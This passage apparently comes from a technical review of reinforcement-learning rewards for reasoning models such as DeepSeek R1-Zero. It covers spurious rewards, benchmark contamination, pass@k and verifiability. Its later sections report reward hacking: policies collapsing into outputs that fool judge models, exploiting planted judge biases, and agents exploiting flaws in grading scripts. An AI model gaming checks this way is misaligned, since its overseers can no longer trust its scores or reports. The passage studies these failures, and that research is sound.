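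*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. This 24.4-point gain required no training and is larger than the gain from random rewards. The same study found that up to about 20% of the model's outputs on this benchmark were repetitive, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model, so many of its failures were easy to fix. It also found that training on one question brought some improvement beyond what either a format reward or the worked example achieved.

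### Memorised test questions

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they did.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
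| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. One broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and Qwen2.5-7B filled in the rest of the question, about powers of 2, and solved it. This ability disappeared on the newest benchmarks, and Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025 too.

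For a clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems at a time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

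The experiment shows that correct rewards can matter a great deal, but it doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. For example, writing a solution as code that nobody runs may help a model organise an algebra problem but not multiply large numbers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They copied the internal activity of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with false rewards, layer by layer, into the original model. The original model then produced many of the correct answers that the trained model had gained, and the results suggested that the model retrieves answers in layers 18 to 20. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated benchmarks. They did not find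 this pattern in Llama.

The weak point is that the researchers chose their examples by counting a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. On LiveMathBench, where leakage is unlikely, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They suggest the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

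### Random rewards on new problems

In the latest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaked answers are necessary. They trained snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. Each training run lasted 500 steps and used newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

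An early snapshot, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained about half a point with either correct or random rewards. By the end of the main pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. At that stage, the correctness signal explains about 75 of the 79.5 points.

After another five billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text, random rewards now produced an average gain of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. The eight runs varied widely, and the four that reached 59% or more provided most of the gain. At later snapshots, the average change varied erratically, from a loss of 11.8 points to the same gain of 26.8.

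Leaked answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

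A model cannot learn arithmetic from random tokens and coin tosses, so it must already have had the ability. The researchers acknowledge that training may only have taught it a more reliable way of producing answers. The experiment is the clearest demonstration so far of training drawing out an existing ability. Results from the checkpoint saved at the end of the main pretraining show that this can still require a correct reward.

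*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that false rewards produced some gains outside mathematics. Llama improved on two kinds of logic puzzle even though it almost never used code, so training can amplify habits other than Qwen's coding.

### Whether training makes more problems solvable

Average accuracy can rise because a model has learned to solve new problems or because it more consistently solves problems it could already sometimes solve. To separate the two, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

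Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, it has a 92% chance of solving each at least once (its pass@256). If training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average accuracy rises from 1% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one of the researchers' training runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

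With many attempts, a model can also reach the correct answer by guessing. Random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the correct AIME answer within 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. With one ambiguous case left out, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

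These results fit the eliciting view well, but none of the models was R1-Zero. The researchers also leave open whether much longer training would change the outcome. The base model's advantage has limited practical use, because someone has to find the one right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

Nobody knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, so it is hard to say what counts as new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

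On problems of familiar length, training improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, as in the experiments with Qwen. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than any in the pretraining data. Training on problems far too hard for the model did not produce such gains.

They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular setting for the word problems. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to that setting when it made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

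The findings suggest that each side of the dispute was right about different problems. The two sides also define reasoning differently. The small models learned to carry out longer chains of operations that they already knew individually, which counts as new reasoning if it is defined by the problems a model can solve, but not if it is defined by the steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can add reasoning capacity when it introduces problems in a planned order of difficulty.

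### What this implies for R1-Zero

No outside group has retrained DeepSeek-V3-Base with a false reward, and DeepSeek has not reported such a run. Any estimate of how much the correctness signal improved R1-Zero therefore has to come from much smaller models with different pretraining, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 1% as many parameters.

The available evidence suggests that random rewards would not have improved R1-Zero much on AIME. Most of the base model's rollouts on such problems were wrong, and Chen and colleagues argue that a model in that position gains little from random rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. The clipping bias may also have been weak. If DeepSeek used the same very high clipping limit for R1-Zero as for the first stage of R1, only tokens with a probability below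 about 9% could have reached it.

Memorised contest answers are also unlikely to explain most of the improvement. R1, which was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero, solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, a contest held after R1's release. This evidence is indirect because R1 had further training, but it shows that a model trained from this base can reach that level on new problems.

Rewarding correct answers probably produced most of R1-Zero's improvement on hard mathematics, but it is much less likely to have taught the model its basic methods. The base model had been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning and already produced some reflective passages, and DeepSeek's small models made no real progress with similar training. R1-Zero may well have learned to combine familiar steps into longer solutions than the base model could produce, as the 100-million-parameter models did,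 but nobody has shown this directly.

A direct test would require no retraining, because DeepSeek has published the weights of both models. Researchers could sample 1,000 outputs per problem from each model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and read the solutions to the hardest ones. That would take 60,000 outputs, about 1% of the number DeepSeek generated to train R1-Zero.

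## How far the design depends on verifiable tasks

R1-Zero's reward needs a program that can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and many useful tasks have no such program. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that pure reinforcement learning succeeds only with a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks like writing. Tasks can be verifiable to different degrees, so how many this requirement excludes depends on what counts as a check.

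### Degrees of verifiability

| What decides whether an output is right | Example | How the check goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that can both confirm and reject | A contest sum with the answer 12 | It rejects a right answer in unusual notation |
| A judge with a reference answer | A short factual answer | It misses a paraphrase or falls for a misleading phrase |
| A check that can only expose errors | A program with few tests | It passes a bug that no test covers |
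| No agreed standard | A poem | Readers disagree about what is good |

Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the reference answer is "it is less dense than liquid water". The response "water expands when it freezes" is also right, but it shares almost no words with the reference. Rules for rewriting answers can't cover every such case, so a person or a language model has to compare the meanings.

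Passing a small set of tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, although failing one proves it wrong. For example, the substring program that ignored the rule about neighbouring letters still gave the right answer on both published examples.

Even with poetry, a program can check some things, such as whether a sonnet has fourteen lines. But it can't determine whether the sonnet is good, and experienced readers may disagree about that too.

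A task's place in the table depends partly on how developers pose and check it. DeepSeek made chemistry questions checkable by making them multiple choice, and thorough hidden tests can give an almost yes-or-no verdict on a program. More tasks therefore become verifiable as developers find better ways to pose questions and build checks.

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs, which an answer matcher can't check. A proof problem already states the conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong.

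DeepSeek left writing out of R1-Zero's training because it had no reliable reward for it. When it made R1, it covered writing mainly with supervised examples. About 178,000 of R1's 805,000 fine-tuning examples were general ones such as creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek then limited reinforcement learning on such tasks to a few hundred steps.

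Large-scale software engineering had a more practical obstacle, which was that its tests take a long time to run. R1-Zero's training run took 198 hours and collected its rollouts in 650 rounds. If testing one code change took ten minutes, waiting for the results would have added 108 hours, even with enough machines to test every rollout in a round at once. DeepSeek proposed running the tests asynchronously in future, or using them to select examples for supervised training instead. It also expected to fix R1's weakness at using tools and producing structured output soon, because suitable training environments are easy to build.

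DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to surpass human ability on any task a verifier can evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans". That goes too far, because reinforcement learning also requires the model to succeed sometimes.

### R1-Zero's scores outside mathematics

R1-Zero's benchmark scores are very uneven. The table compares them, as percentages, with those of the finished R1 and two intermediate models. DeepSeek fine-tuned the first intermediate model on a few thousand examples. It then produced the second by training the first with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers rules could check.

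| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the rule-based stage | After the rule-based stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 53.3 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a language model to pick the better of two responses to a user's request. R1-Zero did poorly on both, which fits the view that its training helped only where a rule could check the answer. Presentation may also have hurt its scores, since R1-Zero had learned to give a bare final answer after its reasoning.

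IF-Eval doesn't fit that explanation. It tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and R1-Zero still scored only 46.6%. Aider-Polyglot consists of programming exercises with tests, and R1-Zero scored 12.2%. DeepSeek's rewards didn't depend on following instructions about length or presenting code edits in the form a tool expects. So the low scores reflect what DeepSeek chose to train on as well as what rules can check.

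The rule-based stage in R1's training is a cleaner test because it allows a comparison of the same model before and after that stage. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME, almost 19 on Aider-Polyglot and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, while IF-Eval barely changed and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. Training on checkable questions seems to improve other reasoning tasks too, but to help much less when responses are judged by whether people like them.

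R1's large gains on the two preference benchmarks came mostly from its final stage, which included learned rewards. In that stage, its scores rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard. DeepSeek used the ArenaHard prompt format when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses for the helpfulness reward model, so the training reward and the benchmark were based on similar judgments. The higher ArenaHard score could therefore reflect better responses or a closer fit to what such judges prefer.

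### Short answers and a judge

DeepSeek trusts a language model to judge short answers against a reference answer, but it used the verdicts only to choose fine-tuning examples, not as a reward. The example prompt has the model analyse the response before giving a verdict. To count as correct, a response must agree with the reference in both its reasoning and its conclusion, which is a stricter test than R1-Zero's answer matcher.

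Judges are attractive because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, compared with 86% to 93% in mathematics.

Later experiments undermine DeepSeek's confidence in judges that are given reference answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted up to 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B up to 66.8%, and GPT-4o up to 14.6%. When the researchers trained a policy with a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:".

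The figure for Qwen2.5-72B is surprising because Huang and colleagues found that gibberish, empty symbols and misleading prefixes almost never fooled the same model. The two studies used different prompts and phrases, which presumably explains the gap. A judge can therefore resist one set of attacks but not another, so a good test result is weak evidence that the judge will be reliable in training.

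Developers can repair a judge after finding a weakness, but this requires the retraining that worried DeepSeek. In another study in the survey, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses across two datasets, but a new search found other tricks that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Using several judges helps only to a limited extent because they make similar mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

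### Rewards without a verifier

Some researchers remove the judge and compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes its reasoning, and a program then measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. If that probability is 0.6 after one chain of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the first chain receives a higher reward.

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. When only one wording is right, this gives the same average reward as exact matching, because a policy that assigns the reference answer a probability of 0.6 would write it in 60% of attempts. It also shares the main weakness of exact matching, in that reasoning that leads to a correct paraphrase receives little reward. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly.

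RLPR, a related method, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one unusual word with a probability of 0.01. Multiplying gives about 0.004, so the one unusual word reduces the reward almost to zero, but the average is about 0.81.

The researchers compared RLPR's reward with human labels on general questions. The reward scored a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule. This is a real improvement for short answers in subjects where rules fail. But the method still needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for tasks without one, such as writing a poem.

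Other methods also work without a reference answer. The policy answers a question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. A wrong label can still produce mostly right rewards. Suppose three of 16 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 12 give different wrong answers. The three that match the label are wrongly rewarded and the right one is wrongly denied a reward, but the other 12 correctly get nothing. In one study, 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training, although only 37% of the labels were.

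With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. But the reward favours agreement even when the shared answer is wrong, so a policy can get a higher reward by making its answers more uniform. Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Every reward of this general kind that the same study tested on a large training set eventually collapsed, even the most stable by roughly step 1,000, a tenth of the length of R1-Zero's training.

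### Checks that can only expose errors

For many practical tasks, developers can check for some kinds of failure but can't confirm success. Xu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it on zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, using a program that checked only whether each answer had the right format and permitted values. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but it rejected only 35% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B, and 73% of the answers it passed were wrong.

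They also had the language model look for errors in solutions to olympiad problems. About 96% of the solutions it flagged were wrong. But it flagged only 12.5% of the wrong solutions, so the lack of a flag was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

Unlike GRPO, the researchers' method, NOPO, never rewards an output for passing. It only makes failed outputs less probable, and the strength of the push is proportional to

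(passing outputs ÷ group size) × 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the failed output's current log probability minus its log probability under a reference model, and β controls how quickly the push fades. The second factor is 1 when both models give the output the same probability. With β at 1, it drops to 0.22 when the output is an eighth as probable as under the reference model. The first factor is 0.25 if four of 16 outputs pass and zero if none do, because the group then contains no plausible alternative to move towards.

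Across five benchmarks, NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. Qwen3-8B averaged 52.1% with NOPO and 48.3% with GRPO. GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with Qwen3-8B on the olympiad problems, where the model checked its own work.

These scores count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. They are less useful than they look for NOPO's intended tasks, because a user without a complete check can't pick out the right attempt. NOPO still avoids one form of reward hacking. A wrong output that passes an incomplete check earns no direct reward, although it increases the penalty on failed outputs in its group.

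### Proofs in words and in formal language

DeepSeek returned to proofs in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. Starting from proofs that experts had scored, DeepSeek trained a language model to grade written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the grades as the main reward for training a model to write proofs. A grader can give the right grade but cite a flaw that doesn't exist, so DeepSeek added a check on whether the cited flaws were real. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work and received a higher reward when its assessment was accurate.

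The finished model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a lot of computation per problem. DeepSeek had therefore succeeded in using a neural reward on a reasoning task, an approach it had rejected for R1-Zero. But as the model improved, its proofs became harder to grade, and DeepSeek needed the extra computation it had worried about to label new proofs and retrain the grader.

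When the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so no judge is needed. This check is deterministic, like R1-Zero's, but stricter because it covers the whole argument rather than just the final answer.

The remaining weakness is the translation, because the kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A careless translation might require a proof about every whole number that is both greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is trivially provable. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five formal benchmarks, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. The auditors proved 398 of these findings mechanically.

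An imperfect translation can still be useful in training. In another study in the survey, a program accepted the most common answer to a question only if a Lean proof supported it. Automatic translation and proof together were right in 84.5% of the cases they accepted. One model trained with this filter averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% when trained with the true answers.

DeepSeek combined both approaches when it tested its 2026 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that writes solutions in ordinary language and filters them by checking its own work. The remaining solutions then guide an agent that writes the Lean proof. DeepSeek counted a problem as solved only if a strict formal checker accepted the result, so errors in the model's self-checking could waste effort but could not cause a wrong proof to be counted as correct.

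### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into smaller ones. A rubric for a sonnet about a lighthouse might give one point for fourteen lines, one for mentioning the lighthouse and two for a closing couplet that changes the meaning of the earlier lines. A judge model checks the poem against each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. A poem that meets only the first two criteria would get a reward of 0.5.

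Rubrics make scores more consistent, but they don't create an agreed standard. Someone still has to choose the criteria, and a dull poem could satisfy all of them. A rubric can fail because the judge misreads the output or because the criteria leave out what matters.

Gupta and Joshi report evidence of both. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not met grew from 39% to 65%, so the policy's new credit came increasingly from the judge's mistakes.

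A stronger judge prevented that growth, but when other judges compared the responses without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy the criteria but had become worse overall. Better criteria help somewhat. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a policy trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for one trained with rubrics written without them.

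DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training, which gave the model less time to learn to exploit them. In one experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a limit of a few hundred steps probably reduces exploitation without ruling it out.

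Using judges that reason before scoring does not prevent reward hacking either. In another experiment, policies trained with such judges learned to get undeservedly high scores from the separate, stronger judge used to measure success. Their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. High scores on benchmarks judged by models are therefore weak evidence of good writing unless people also read the results.

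Developers can also train a model to write the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this for long research reports, where each question needs its own criteria. A rubric-writing model trained with reinforcement learning gave better results on every measure than general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. People no longer have to write criteria for every question, but the rubric-writing model is another learned component that a policy could exploit.

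Several large developers now use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The survey notes that developers often only partly document these practices, so outsiders can't tell how much the rubrics contribute or how often models exploit them.

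### DeepSeek's generative reward models

DeepSeek began work on a more general replacement for rules soon after it released R1. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) presented DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model that writes its own criteria for each request, then critiques the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10.

In an early test, the researchers asked Google's Gemma-2-27B to pick the better response in a set of difficult chat comparisons. It was right 59.1% of the time without written criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself, and 68.0% with criteria the researchers had filtered to keep only those that led to correct verdicts. Good criteria helped, but the filtering required the correct verdicts, which a judge would not have in normal use.

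They therefore trained Gemma-2-27B to write better criteria, using a method similar to R1-Zero's. Each training example had several responses, one of them marked as the best. The judge received a reward of 1 if it gave that response the highest score and −1 otherwise, and GRPO updated the model based on these rewards. They used no format reward, relying instead on a stronger KL penalty to keep the output in the required layout.

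Recorded preferences make judging a verifiable task. A rule can't score a poem, but it can check whether a judge agrees with a recorded preference between two poems. The approach still depends on the quality of those preferences, which also lack an agreed standard.

The table shows average accuracy across four reward model benchmarks, and accuracy on one of them, PPE Correctness, which covers tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-BTRM is a conventional reward model that the researchers trained from the same base model.

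| Judge | Average | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, best half of 32 judgments | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |

The judge writes different criteria each time, so Liu and colleagues could improve its verdicts by adding up the scores from many attempts. In the last DeepSeek-GRM row, a second reward model discards the less reliable half of the judgments. This version had the highest average in their comparison, ahead of much larger models.

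Even with 32 judgments, it did worse than the conventional reward model on tasks with checkable answers. These results give no reason to replace the rules for the mathematics and code on which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Judging each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts 32 times would also have required about 170 million written critiques.

The tests used fixed sets of responses, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge. Liu and colleagues left using the judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

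### The reward design of 2026

For R1's general requests, DeepSeek had used conventional reward models, which give a single numerical score. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4*, it had replaced them with rubrics and a generative judge, but it still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

Most unusually, DeepSeek trains the same policy network to write responses and to score them against the rubrics. DeepSeek says this needs only a small amount of varied human annotation, because the model can apply its own reasoning when scoring, and describes the scores as "highly robust".

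Using one network as both writer and judge addresses DeepSeek's objection to retraining a separate reward model, because each update to the network also updates the judge. The objection about reward hacking is harder to dismiss, because the network may both write and approve a kind of argument that it wrongly treats as sound. The majority-vote experiments show how a model can reinforce its own mistakes without external correction.

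DeepSeek-V4 has outside corrections from the rubrics and human annotations. Testing whether they are enough would require comparing the judge's scores with independent human ratings throughout training. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their mathematics verifier, using GPT-4o as the reference instead of human raters.

DeepSeek also dropped the kind of mixed-reward stage it had used for R1. It trained DeepSeek-V4's specialist models with rewards suited to their subjects, then merged more than ten of them by training a single model to imitate them on outputs that the single model had generated. The mathematics specialist guided this model on mathematics, and the coding specialist guided it on code. Keeping the rewards separate stops a flawed reward for writing from directly interfering with the mathematics specialist's training. The final model could still copy any bad habits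 that a specialist had learned from its reward.

DeepSeek largely left software engineering out of R1's reinforcement learning and complained that evaluation was slow. The later *DeepSeek-V4* describes infrastructure for this work that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once. The system records every command and its result, so if training is interrupted, it can replay finished work instead of repeating it. This addresses the slow evaluation and suggests that the obstacle was engineering rather than the nature of the task.

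Tests can run faster and still be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited flaws in the grading scripts for tool-using agents in 0% to 22.3% of cases. In the same study, tightening the scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. The survey found no studies of how such flaws affect training, as opposed to testing.

These checks matter more as DeepSeek moves towards agents that work for longer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model released in September, presents cheaper long-running agents as a main benefit of the new design. An agent that spends hours changing a large program can pass every available test and still make the program worse in ways no test covers. For much of this work, therefore, a check can expose errors but can't confirm success.
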